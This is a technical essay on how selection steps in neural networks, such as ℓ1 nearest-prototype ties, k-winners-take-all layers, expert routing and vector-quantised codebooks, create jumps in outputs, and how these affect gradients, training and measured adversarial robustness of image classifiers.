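The vector with the largest first coordinate a, (2/3, 1/3), wins wherever x > y, which is the region below the diagonal x = y. Above the diagonal, the vector with the smallest a, (1/4, 3/4), wins. The other two vectors never win outright. The winner therefore changes only at the diagonal, which is 0.1/√2, or about 0.07, away from the point (0.6, 0.5).

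With Euclidean distance, the nearest vector depends only on x − y, and the square splits into four diagonal bands with borders at x − y = −5/12, −1/6 and 1/6.

The ℓ1 distance behaves differently. The distance from (x, y) to (a, 1 − a) is

|x − a| + |y − (1 − a)| = |x − a| + |(1 − y) − a|.

This is the distance from a to x plus the distance from a to 1 − y. If a lies between x and 1 − y, the sum equals the distance between x and 1 − y. All vectors with a in that range are therefore equally far from the point, and every other vector is farther away.

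At the point (0.9, 0.9), the two numbers are 0.9 and 0.1, and all four values of a lie between them. The four ℓ1 distances all equal 0.8: 0.4 + 0.4 for (1/2, 1/2), 0.233 + 0.567 for (2/3, 1/3), 0.567 + 0.233 for (1/3, 2/3) and 0.65 + 0.15 for (1/4, 3/4).

To find how much of the square is tied, cut the interval from 0 to 1 at the four values of a. The pieces have lengths 1/4, 1/12, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The numbers x and 1 − y each fall into one of them, and the area of each combination is the product of the two lengths. If both fall into the same piece, no a lies between them. The total area of these cases is

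1/16 + 1/144 + 1/36 + 1/36 + 1/9 = 17/72.

If they fall into neighbouring pieces, exactly one a lies between them, and this case also has an area of 17/72. Both cases have a single nearest vector, except for ties along lines. Together they cover 17/36 of the square, and at least two vectors tie in the remaining 19/36. All four tie when one number falls into the first piece and the other into the last, which has an area of 2 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/6.

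| Vectors at the smallest ℓ1 distance | Share of the unit square |
|---|---|
| One | 17/36 (47.2%) |
| Two | 8/36 (22.2%) |
| Three | 5/36 (13.9%) |
| Four | 6/36 (16.7%) |

Such areas appear in geometry problems about competing shops in a city with a street grid, where ℓ1 distance is the walking distance. *Competitive Location Problems* (Byrne, Fekete and colleagues, 2020) calls them neutral zones, because neither shop is nearer. In the plane, they arise exactly when the two locations differ by equal amounts horizontally and vertically. *Multidimensional Manhattan Preferences* (Chen, Nöllenburg and colleagues, 2022) notes that an ℓ1 border can fill a volume in any number of dimensions, whereas a Euclidean border never does.

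The demonstration has tied areas because its four vectors all lie on the line x + y = 1, which makes every pair meet this condition. Moving (1/2, 1/2) to (0.51, 0.5) would shrink the tied areas that involve it to lines, but the tied areas among the other three vectors would remain.

For longer patches, a tie can fill a volume only if the differences between the two filters' entries can be given signs that make them add up to zero. Differences of 3, 1 and 2 meet this condition because 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. Filters with weights drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never meet it. Filters with weights rounded to small integers could meet it often, since a 3 × 3 × 3 filter has 27 differences and therefore more than a hundred million ways to choose the signs.

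### Tie-breaking and rounding

If a fixed rule breaks ties, the sets of points won by different vectors are not dense in each other, even when the vectors tie over a whole area. For example, if the program picks the tied vector that comes first in the list above, (1/2, 1/2) wins the upper right and lower left quarters of the square and a small triangle in each of the other two. The rest of the lower right quarter goes to (2/3, 1/3), and the rest of the upper left is split between (1/3, 2/3) and (1/4, 3/4). This gives four regions with straight edges. Any other fixed order also gives finitely many simple regions.

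That holds in exact arithmetic. A computer rounds 1/3 and 2/3 when it stores them, and may round again after each subtraction and addition. Where all four distances should be equal, a rounding difference in the last digit decides the winner. The table shows the results of ordinary 64-bit arithmetic at four points where all four vectors tie exactly.

| Point | To (1/2, 1/2) | To (2/3, 1/3) | To (1/3, 2/3) | To (1/4, 3/4) | First smallest |
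|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.7999999999999999 | 0.7999999999999999 | 0.8 | (2/3, 1/3) |
| (0.1, 0.2) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7000000000000001 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.5999999999999999 | 0.5999999999999999 | 0.6000000000000001 | (2/3, 1/3) |

These four points form a small chequerboard of two winners, so rounding error is probably the source of the scattered pattern that Turnbull and Čevora saw. This is an inference, because their description gives neither the number format nor the tie-breaking rule, and both affect the picture. For example, with 64-bit numbers and the first-in-list rule, the rectangle around (0.9, 0.9) where all four vectors tie would be a single colour, because rounding never makes another vector strictly nearer than (1/2, 1/2) there.

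A well-known example from geometry shows how irregular such patterns can be. In *Classroom Examples of Robustness Problems in Geometric Computations*, Kettner, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2006) used a program to determine on which side of a straight line a point lies. They tested a grid of 256 × 256 neighbouring floating-point positions near the line and coloured each one by the answer. The pictures showed blocks and stripes instead of the expected band of "on the line" answers with nearly straight edges. The program put some points on the wrong side, and one picture had isolated "on the line" answers almost 100 grid steps away. Calculating with extra digits reduced the number of errors, but the pattern remained irregular.

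The whole grid was less than 10⁻¹³ wide, so an ordinary plot would not show the irregularity. The ℓ1 ties, however, cover more than half of the unit square, so rounding errors can determine the winner over a large area.

The half-margin guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding can also make it fail very close to a tie. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that a network run in floating-point arithmetic is not a Lipschitz function, because the difference that rounding can make to two outputs does not shrink as the inputs get closer. Murray searched three image classifiers for inputs at which this invalidates a margin-based certificate. The radii of the false certificates depended on the floating-point precision.

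| Precision | Radii at which Murray found false certificates |
|---|---|
| 16 bits | about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| 32 bits | about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64 bits | about 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

A search over ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificate in 32-bit arithmetic at the radii normally used for these classifiers (0.141 to 0.3). For naturally trained networks at that precision, rounding seems to matter only extremely close to a border.

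Turnbull and Čevora extend their conclusion to max-pooling, which they say creates "the exact kind of undifferentiability" seen in the ℓ1 filtering. Both operations have kinks, but max-pooling passes on the winning value, while the scattered pattern in their demonstration shows which vector won. A plot of the corresponding value, the smallest distance, would look smooth apart from creases. At (0.1, 0.1), for example, that distance is 0.8 to within about 10⁻¹⁶, whichever vector wins. The demonstration is therefore relevant to layers that use the winner's identity, and mainly to those whose filters tie over whole areas.

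### Filters that respond by distance without choosing

Networks such as AdderNet compute distances throughout but do not select the nearest filter. Each filter's response is the negative ℓ1 distance between the filter and the patch, and the layer passes on all the responses. Every response is continuous in the patch, with a kink wherever an entry of the patch equals the corresponding entry of the filter. Two filters at equal distances cause no discontinuity because the layer does not choose between them.

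Such filters are still attractive because they avoid multiplications. A 3 × 3 adder filter on a feature map with 512 channels saves 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 of them for every output number. *Secure and Efficient $L^p$-Norm Computation for Two-Party Learning Applications* (2025) considers AdderNet for computations between two parties who keep their data secret from each other.

A continuous network can still be sensitive to small input changes. If every entry of the patch changes by d, an ℓ1 distance over 4,608 entries can change by 4,608d. AdderNet also needs batch normalisation because its responses are never positive, and this rescaling changes the Lipschitz constant again. Zhang and colleagues report that AdderNet is not robust even to perturbations limited in the ℓ1 norm, and that it would still have no robustness guarantee if batch normalisation were removed.

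Moving a patch by d in the ℓ1 norm changes each filter's response by at most d, but a layer has many filters. With 64 of them, the changes can add up to 64d. With Euclidean distances and the Euclidean norm, the factor is √64 = 8 instead of 64. In the ℓ∞ norm, only the largest change counts, so the responses together change by at most d, however many filters there are. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the ℓ∞ distance, which keeps the factor at 1 through any number of layers.

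An ℓ∞ distance is a maximum, so its gradient reaches only the winning entry, as in max-pooling. When a unit has thousands of inputs, most of its weights receive no gradient in a given training step. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) describes the ℓ∞ distance's lack of smoothness as a major challenge in training.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by first training with a smoother distance. They raised each absolute difference to the power p, added the results and took the p-th root. For moderate p, every entry that differs from the filter contributes to the gradient, and as p grows the result approaches the largest difference. They started at p = 8, raised p to 1,000 over most of the training, and used the exact ℓ∞ distance for the last 50 passes through the data.

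## Layers that keep only the winners

Winner-take-all layers, unlike AdderNet's, pass on only the largest responses and set the rest to zero. The next layer receives each winner's position as well as its value, so the output jumps when a different response wins. Xiao and colleagues deliberately built networks with many such jumps to defend against adversarial perturbations.

### One winner per group or k per layer

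A local winner-take-all layer divides its values into groups and keeps the largest value in each. A k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) layer keeps the k largest values in the whole layer. Unlike max-pooling, both leave the feature maps at their original size.

Because layers differ in size, Xiao and colleagues fix the fraction of values to keep, called the sparsity ratio γ, and calculate k from it. In a convolutional network, each layer keeps its k largest values across all filters and positions. A stronger response in one corner of the image can therefore displace a weak winner in the opposite corner. A layer with 64 feature maps of 32 × 32 has 65,536 values and keeps 6,553 of them at γ = 0.1.

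Stephen Grossberg described a network in 1982 that could identify the largest of N numbers, and Majani and colleagues extended it to the k largest in 1989. These early networks indicated only whether each number was a winner. The local winner-take-all layers that Srivastava and colleagues proposed in 2013 also pass on the winner's value, and were meant to keep a network from forgetting old tasks while it learned new ones. Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues (2021) give a biological motivation in *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, citing evidence that neurons with similar functions form blocks in which only one neuron is active at a time.

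### The size of the jump

If the window (0.80, 0.79, 0.20, 0.10) is one group of a local winner-take-all layer, the output is (0.80, 0, 0, 0). Adding 0.02 to the second entry changes the output to (0, 0.81, 0, 0), a Euclidean distance of 1.14 from the original output. The same change moves max-pooling's output by 0.01.

With k = 2, this change would cause no jump, because the layer would keep the first two entries both before and after it. The output would move by only 0.02. A k-WTA layer jumps only when the weakest winner and the strongest loser change places. The jump is then √2 times the value at which they tie, as in unpooling.

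ReLU also replaces values with zero, but without a jump, because a value has already shrunk to zero when ReLU starts to remove it. A k-WTA layer removes values below a cut-off that depends on the layer's other values, so a value that falls below a positive cut-off jumps from there to zero. If the layer's values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the cut-off is about 0.84 when the layer keeps the top 20% (γ = 0.2) and about 1.28 when it keeps the top 10% (γ = 0.1). Keeping fewer values therefore makes each jump larger.

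The next layer multiplies the surviving values by its weights, and these can enlarge the jump or cancel it. Let entry i drop out and entry j replace it, let x* be their common value at the tie, and let w_i and w_j be their weights in some unit of the next layer. That unit's response then jumps by

(w_j − w_i) x*.

In the example window, suppose a unit has the weights (3, −3, 0, 0). When the winner changes, its response falls from 3 × 0.80 = 2.40 to −3 × 0.81 = −2.43. If ReLU replaced the winner-take-all step, both entries would reach the unit, and its response would go from 0.03 to −0.03. With weights of 300 and −300, the winner-take-all response would fall from 240 to −243, while with two equal weights of 3 it would only rise from 2.40 to 2.43. The size of the jump depends on the weights, so the selection step alone does not limit it.

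In a deep network, a jump in one layer's output can also change which units win in the next layer, even when the winners led by a wide margin. A k-WTA network consists of linear pieces, one for each set of winners, but unlike the pieces of a ReLU network, they don't meet at their edges.

### Why wide layers have closely spaced jumps

How far must an input move before some winner changes? Xiao and colleagues answer this for a single layer with m inputs, l outputs, independent random weights from a bell curve and no biases. Multiplying the input by a positive number scales all the outputs equally and leaves the winners unchanged, so only the part of a change that is perpendicular to the input counts. Their first theorem applies to sparsity ratios below 0.48 and says that the winners at x differ from those at every input whose perpendicular change Δ satisfies

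‖Δ‖² ≥ β‖x‖²,

provided that the layer is wide enough:

l ≥ C · (M/(γβ)) · log(M/(γβ)), where M = m + log(1/δ).

Here β is between 0 and 1, and C is a sufficiently large constant. With probability at least 99%, none of the random filters is unusually long. When this holds, the statement fails for a given x with probability at most δ · 2⁻ᵐ. Ignoring the logarithm, making the layer four times as wide halves the distance at which a flip is guaranteed.

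The proof starts with a slight rotation of the input in one direction. In a wide layer, many outputs lie just above the cut-off and many just below it. The rotation moves each of them by a random amount, so it is very likely that at least one winner changes places with a loser. The proof then extends this result to all directions by covering them with a finite set of closely spaced ones. The result also holds for larger rotations because the inputs that share a set of winners form a convex region, as the cells of nearest prototypes do, and a straight path that has left a convex region cannot re-enter it.

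The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For an image of 3,072 numbers, with γ = 0.1 and a change one tenth of the image's length, β is 0.01 and the formula requires about 46 million outputs times the unknown constant C. The theorem also does not cover trained convolutional layers, whose filters act on small patches and share their weights across positions.

A rough estimate suggests that actual jumps are much closer together. For 1,000 values drawn independently from the bell curve above, the average gap between the weakest winner and the strongest loser at γ = 0.1 is about 0.006, and for 65,536 values it is about 0.00009. The theorem needs far more outputs because it guarantees a flip in every direction of change at once.

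By the same estimate, each flip matters less in a wide layer. One flip changes the output by about 1.81, which is 10% of the output's length with 1,000 values but only 1.2% with 65,536. Widening the layer thus replaces a few large steps with many relatively small ones, although later layers may enlarge them again.

### Why training still works

Xiao and colleagues' second theorem offers a reason why the jumps need not obstruct training, even though training also follows gradients, with respect to the weights instead of the pixels. If no two images in a finite training set point in nearly the same direction, k stays fixed, and the random layer is wide enough, then with high probability no two images share a winner. A further theorem shows that a single set of output weights can then give every image any desired score, because each image has at least one unit to itself.

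This separation cannot occur at the sparsity ratios used in practice. At γ = 0.1, a tenth of the units win for each image, so at most ten images could have entirely separate winners, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that real winners overlap, but describe the overlap as weak. They also argue, more practically, that one weight update changes the winners for only a few images, so the jumps nearly disappear in the sum over all images. In their plots, the training loss changed smoothly as the weights moved, while the scores for a single image jumped as its pixels changed.

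Training became slow when γ was 0.2 or less. For γ = 0.1 without adversarial training, the researchers therefore trained at 0.2 for 50 passes through the data and then lowered γ by 0.005 every two passes. When γ was below about 0.1, accuracy fell sharply on both unaltered and perturbed images.

### The reported gain in robustness

The most effective attacks use the gradient to find pixel changes that raise the score of a wrong label. Xiao and colleagues reasoned that a gradient is useless if the network jumps to a different linear piece after a tiny step. They expected adversarial examples to become hard to find, but not to disappear.

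They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, by replacing every ReLU with k-WTA. Attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.031, or about 8/255. The table shows the results at γ = 0.1, with robust accuracy measured under the most successful of five attacks. TRADES and free adversarial training are variants of adversarial training.

| Training | Unaltered images, ReLU | Unaltered images, k-WTA | Robust accuracy, ReLU | Robust accuracy, k-WTA |
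|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 89.3% | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 78.9% | 43.6% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Free adversarial | 82.6% | 78.4% | 41.6% | 49.1% |

Robust accuracy rose by 5 to 13 percentage points, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by 3 to 5 points. Local winner-take-all that kept the same share of activations did worse. Its robust accuracy was 3.7% with ordinary training and 46.6% with adversarial training, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell by 10 to 12 points.

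Xiao and colleagues also tested whether perturbations made on one network would fool a separately trained copy. With ordinary training, the ReLU copy labelled 4.8% of the perturbed images correctly and the k-WTA copy labelled 71.2% correctly. They considered this the strongest attack available to someone who cannot see the network's weights, so the result seemed to show that k-WTA had done more than disable the gradients.

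### A slope hidden by steps

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested the released networks in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, with γ = 0.1 and changes of up to 8/255. Robust accuracy fell to 0% for the network with ordinary training and to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

To see why the first tests had failed, they plotted how far the correct label's score led the next one as an image changed in a random direction. The lead stayed nearly constant over very short distances and jumped to a new level between them, all within changes of at most 0.1% of the input. The gradient correctly described the short flat stretch around the image but not the trend across levels.

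A staircase function has the same property. Suppose it rises from 0 to 1 in 1,000 equal steps as x goes from 0 to 1. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined, so a test that relies on the slope detects no effect of x. But moving x from 0.2 to 0.7 raises the function by 0.5, the same as for the straight line y = x. Tramèr and colleagues' successful test measured the trend over a wider neighbourhood, where the small steps average out.

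Researchers call this gradient masking. The network remains vulnerable, but attackers can no longer find the vulnerability by following its gradients. Xiao and colleagues knew that earlier defences of this kind had failed because attackers could approximate the hidden gradients. They thought k-WTA would be different because they knew of no smooth approximation to it and expected any approximation's errors to build up across layers. The re-evaluation shows that an attacker does not need to approximate each layer accurately.

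The jumps may also have caused additional errors. Tramèr and colleagues saw the scores fluctuate so much that an ordinary attack sometimes seemed to find a wrong label by chance. They suggest that fluctuations this large could create adversarial examples near inputs that a ReLU network would classify correctly with high confidence.

k-WTA made adversarially trained networks less robust. The ReLU version had kept 43.6% accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' tests, while the k-WTA version kept 0.16% under the stronger attack. If misleading gradients keep the training procedure from finding strong perturbations, the network trains on weak ones and remains vulnerable to strong ones. The jumps thus interfered with the defence as well as its evaluation.

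The transfer result was also misleading because two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside when trained from different starting weights, so a perturbation made for one often fails on the other. Tramèr and colleagues note that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. A robust accuracy of 71.2% under such an attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

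A second independent test gave the attacker no access to the weights. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) trained a substitute network on the labels that the defended network returned, then used perturbations computed on the substitute to attack the defended network. On CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, k-WTA without adversarial training did about as well as an undefended network or slightly worse in almost all cases. They attribute the slightly worse results on CIFAR-10 to lower accuracy on unaltered images, which came from differences between two software libraries and not necessarily from k-WTA.

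Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a check for whether the attack used in an evaluation is strong enough. It replaces only the last layer of the defended network, training the new layer to give a different label to some points at the permitted distance from the image. This guarantees that an adversarial example exists, so an attack that cannot find one is too weak to show that the original network is robust. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this check. Zimmermann and colleagues list non-continuous activation functions among the mechanisms that can hinder an attack.

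### Drawing the winner at random

Later designs keep the competition but choose the winner at random. In the stochastic local winner-take-all layers of Panousis and colleagues, larger values are more likely to win. Each value's probability is e raised to that value, divided by the sum of these exponentials across the window. For the window (0.80, 0.79, 0.20, 0.10), the probabilities are 33%, 33%, 18% and 16%. The layer passes the chosen value through and sets the others to zero.

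Drawing the winner at random makes individual outputs less stable but removes the jump from their average. Two passes with the same window can give (0.80, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.79, 0, 0), which are 1.12 apart. However, adding 0.02 to the second entry raises its probability of being drawn only from 32.6% to 33.1%, and the average output moves by about 0.01. Because the probabilities change continuously with the input, the scores of a whole network of such layers, averaged over all possible draws, also have no jumps.

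On MNIST handwritten digits, a network with two units per block kept 93.5% accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient. The evaluation followed the procedure of an earlier defence based on error-correcting codes, and some of the networks also used those codes. Tramèr and colleagues had broken that defence, along with twelve others, the year before, which makes good results under its procedure somewhat suspect.

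*Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis, 2021) reported much larger gains. It combined adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks in which several feature maps compete separately at each position. The largest network labelled 92.26% of unaltered images correctly. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with changes of up to 8/255, it labelled 82.60% correctly, compared with 65.88% for the best earlier network in the paper's comparison. When the attack averaged its gradients over 20 random draws, robust accuracy was still 79.00%.

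If these figures held up, this 2021 network would be more robust than the best one in Bunzel's 2026 survey, which scored 75.28%. No independent re-test appears to have been published. Until one is, I would treat 82.60% as an upper limit on the 2021 network's robust accuracy.

One reason for caution is that AutoAttack works less well on randomised networks. It looks for an image that the network misclassifies once, but the network may classify the same image correctly on the next random draw. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that attacks designed to succeed on average over the draws reduced such a defence's accuracy further than AutoAttack did. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) presents another randomised defence and says that it does not treat the defence's score under AutoAttack's random mode as a worst case.

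Randomness itself probably does not protect a network either. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that deterministic versions of several randomised defences were no less robust than the originals. Randomness can also help an attacker who is able to try repeatedly. If a perturbed image fools the network in 5% of random draws, submitting it 20 times gives a 64% chance of at least one wrong label.

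### Hebbian networks

In Hebbian networks, competition also determines which units learn. Hebbian learning strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. It needs no labels and no error signal from later layers. Without competition, many units would learn the same pattern, so typically only or mainly the winner adjusts its weights.

*SoftHebb* (Moraitis, 2021) compared shallow Hebbian networks, trained using soft competition with no single winner, with networks trained by backpropagation. The Hebbian networks were significantly more robust to noise and adversarial attacks, and the perturbations that most disrupted them also looked confusing to people. Soft competition gives every unit a share, so the shares change gradually near a tie. Any gain in robustness must therefore come from what the network has learned, not from jumps between winners that hide its gradients.

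*Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations* (2022) applied related ideas to a deeper convolutional network. The network's first six blocks combine Hebbian and anti-Hebbian learning with normalisation, in which strong responses suppress weak ones, followed by a threshold. This paper, too, reports gains in robustness.

These results come from the designers' own experiments, and it is still unknown whether they would hold under attacks as carefully adapted as those on k-WTA. *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) still cites a 2022 paper for the claim that such networks resist attacks. It gives 80% as the benchmark accuracy for Hebbian networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and 64.6% as the best result for a shallow network with strict winner-take-all competition. The ResNet-18 that Xiao and colleagues tested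 reached 92.9% with ReLU and ordinary training, so Hebbian networks are much less accurate even without an attack.

### Routing an image to selected experts

A mixture of experts selects among whole parts of a network, called experts. For each input, a small component called the router scores the experts and sends the input only to those with the highest scores. The purpose is to save computation, since the other experts do not run.

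Suppose two experts would give a label scores of 2 and −1. If the router sends the image only to the higher-ranked expert and passes on its score unchanged, any change in the image that reverses the ranking, however small, moves the label's score by 3. If the router instead blends the two scores using weights that change smoothly, the label's score no longer jumps, but it still changes steeply if the experts' scores are far apart. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022) shows that the Lipschitz constant can rise for inputs where the router gives similar weights to two very different experts.

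In trained networks, however, the same paper found fairly stable predictions even when perturbations changed the choice of experts considerably, probably because the experts had learned similar functions. The same happens with equal weights in the window example, where the winner changes but the next layer's output hardly does. The drawback is that experts that all do the same thing waste capacity.

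Routing also complicates adversarial training. *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) found that the usual method no longer works well for convolutional networks with experts, because the router and the experts are hard to adapt to each other. The paper's method, AdvMoE, alternates between training the router and training the experts. It raised robust accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points over the original network without experts, while more than halving the computation needed to process an image.

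*Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) identifies the experts as the most vulnerable part of the network. Training based only on the final output can leave some experts weak, and the network fails whenever the router picks one of them. The paper's method therefore trains the experts themselves to resist perturbations, and the paper reports better results under PGD attacks with several routing methods.

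On this evidence, each expert's robustness and the differences among experts matter more than how often the router changes its choice. As with Hebbian networks, the reported gains come from the developers' own tests. The gains are also only 1 to 4 points, so a somewhat stronger attack could erase them.

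## Codebooks: replacing each feature by its nearest stored vector

A layer with a codebook replaces each feature vector with the nearest of a finite set of stored vectors, called codes. This operation, vector quantisation, is nearest-prototype selection that outputs only the winner's identity, so the output jumps wherever the nearest code changes. A winner-take-all layer, by contrast, still passes on the winner's own value. Image generators use vector quantisation to turn a picture into a sequence of symbols, which a language model can process much like words.

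### From image to codes

In *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu introduced the standard design, the vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE). A convolutional encoder shrinks a 128 × 128 colour image to a 32 × 32 grid with one feature vector at each position. The quantiser replaces each feature vector with the nearest of the 512 codes in the codebook, measured by Euclidean distance. A convolutional decoder then rebuilds the image from the chosen codes. Identifying one of 512 codes takes 9 bits, so the grid takes 9,216 bits, about a forty-third of the original image's 393,216. The rebuilt photographs look only slightly blurrier than the originals.

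The decoder receives the codes as vectors, so replacing a code with a similar one changes its input only a little. A network that generates new images instead predicts the codes' index numbers, which don't indicate how similar two codes are. For example, codes 17 and 18 may be no more alike than codes 17 and 400.

Developers now call an encoder together with its codebook an image tokenizer. TiTok describes a whole image with 128 codes from a codebook of 8,192, while UniTok uses eight codebooks of 4,096 codes side by side. Both use transformer encoders but select codes the same way the VQ-VAE does.

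### Training past a step without a slope

The output is constant while a feature vector stays within one cell, so its gradient is zero there, and on a border the gradient does not exist. Ordinary backpropagation would therefore give the encoder no training signal. Van den Oord and colleagues compute the gradient of the reconstruction error at the chosen code and copy it unchanged to the encoder's output, as if the selection step had returned its input. This is called the straight-through estimator.

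Suppose a feature is the single number 0.4 and the codes are 0 and 1, so the quantiser returns 0. If a larger decoder input would reduce the error, the copied gradient pushes the feature upwards, whereas the true gradient would leave it at 0.4. Once the feature passes 0.5, the quantiser returns 1.

The codes receive no gradient from the reconstruction error, so a separate term in the training objective pulls each chosen code towards the features assigned to it. Another term, the commitment loss, pulls the features towards their codes and keeps them from growing without limit. It should also help stability, since a feature close to its code is usually farther from a border where its nearest code would change.

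Copying the gradient gives all features in a cell the same gradient from the decoder, wherever they lie in the cell, because they all produce the same decoder input. *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick* (Fifty, Junkins and colleagues, 2024) instead treats the step from feature to code as a rotation and a rescaling, and holds both fixed during backpropagation. The gradient then depends on the angle between the feature and its code and on their relative length. This improved reconstruction across 11 training set-ups.

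Attackers can copy the gradient too, so the flat cells, like k-WTA's jumps, hide the gradient only from attacks that use the zero slope directly.

### Erased noise and a jump

With the codes 0 and 1, the border lies at 0.5. If noise moves a feature from 0.20 to 0.25, the output stays at 0 and the noise doesn't reach any later layer. If noise moves the same feature from 0.49 to 0.51, the output jumps from 0 to 1, a change 50 times as large as the change in the input. Whenever a feature crosses the border, the output changes by D, the distance between the two codes.

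Adding codes makes the jumps smaller but puts the borders closer together. With codes at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, each jump is only 0.1, but a feature between 0 and 1 is never more than 0.05 from a border. Noise that would have had no effect with two codes can now change which code is nearest.

The triangle inequality limits what the selection step can add. If a feature z moves to z′, and q(z) and q(z′) are the nearest codes, then

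‖q(z′) − q(z)‖ ≤ ‖z′ − z‖ + ‖z − q(z)‖ + ‖z′ − q(z′)‖.

The last two terms are the quantisation errors, the distances from the features to their codes. In the two-code example they are 0.49 each, and together with the input change of 0.02 they add up to the jump of 1. When a codebook is fine enough to make these errors small, the output can change a lot only if the encoder's features do.

There is some evidence that erasing detail helps. *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (2021) fed image classifiers both ordinary pixel features and discrete codes. Robustness improved on seven ImageNet benchmarks whose images differ from the training photographs. These benchmarks don't test perturbations that an attacker has aimed at a border. The classifiers also kept their pixel features, so the result does not show that codes alone would do as well.

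### Turning the jump into a slope

One way to remove the jump is to average the codes instead of choosing one. Agustsson, Mentzer and colleagues (2017), in *Soft-to-Hard Vector Quantization for End-to-End Learning Compressible Representations*, give each code c_j the weight

w_j = exp(−β‖z − c_j‖²) / Σ_k exp(−β‖z − c_k‖²),

which is a softmax of −β times the squared distances. The output is the weighted average of all the codes. It changes continuously with z, and as β grows it approaches the nearest code. Agustsson and colleagues start training with soft weights and gradually harden them.

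To find how steep this average is at a border, take two codes a distance D apart and let t be the feature's position on the line from one to the other. The squared distances are t² and (D − t)², and their difference is 2Dt − D². The weight of the code at the far end is therefore

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2Dt − D²))).

The exponent changes at a rate of 2βD, so w has a slope of 2βD · w(1 − w). The output lies at position Dw, which makes its slope

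2βD² · w(1 − w).

At the border, both weights are 1/2 and the slope is **βD²/2**. For D = 1 and β = 20, it is 10.

| Feature | Nearest code | Average, β = 200 | Average, β = 20 | Average, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.231 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.269 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.401 | 0.490 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.599 | 0.510 |
| Slope at the border | none (jump) | 100 | 10 | 1 |

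At β = 200, the average is continuous, but moving the feature from 0.49 to 0.51 still changes the output by 0.96, almost as much as the jump did. Lowering β to 2 makes crossing the border harmless, but about three quarters of any noise that moves the feature between 0.20 and 0.25 then reaches the output. The average cannot both suppress noise near the codes and remain stable at the border, because an output that stays near 0 around one code and near 1 around the other has to climb steeply somewhere in between.

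The same limit holds for any number of codes. The slope in a given direction is 2β times the weighted variance of the codes' positions along that direction, and a variance is never more than a quarter of the squared range. So the slope cannot exceed βD²/2, where D is now the largest distance between any two codes. The large slope comes from multiplying the squared distances by β before applying the softmax, not from the softmax itself. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the softmax's output changes by at most half as much as its input in every ℓp norm.

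Soft weights can also effectively stop a codebook from quantising its input. In the β = 2 column, each feature produces a different output, so a decoder can work out the original number. Van den Oord and colleagues tried the soft-to-hard method and could not train a VQ-VAE with it from scratch, because the decoder always inverted the soft average.

### Smoothing a maximum

Max-pooling is easier to smooth because its value has a kink and not a jump. The usual replacement for the maximum of x₁, …, x_n is log-sum-exp:

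(1/β) · ln(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βx_n)).

If M is the maximum, the largest of the sum's n terms is e^(βM), so the sum lies between e^(βM) and n·e^(βM). Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives a result between M and M + (ln n)/β, a bound that the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) also gives. The result equals the upper bound when all entries are equal. According to *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing* (2025), no equally smooth convex function can stay much closer to the maximum.

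For the window (0.80, 0.79, 0.20, 0.10) and β = 20, log-sum-exp gives 0.830, below the upper bound of 0.869. Raising the second entry to 0.81 increases the result by 0.01, as in ordinary max-pooling. The gradient changes from about (0.55, 0.45, 0, 0) to about (0.45, 0.55, 0, 0), whereas in ordinary max-pooling it switches entirely from the first entry to the second.

The entries of this gradient are nonnegative and sum to 1, so log-sum-exp has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm for every β. A larger β makes the gradient switch more abruptly but does not make the output steeper. Smoothing the choice of a code, however, produces a slope that grows with β, because the unsmoothed choice jumps from one code to another.

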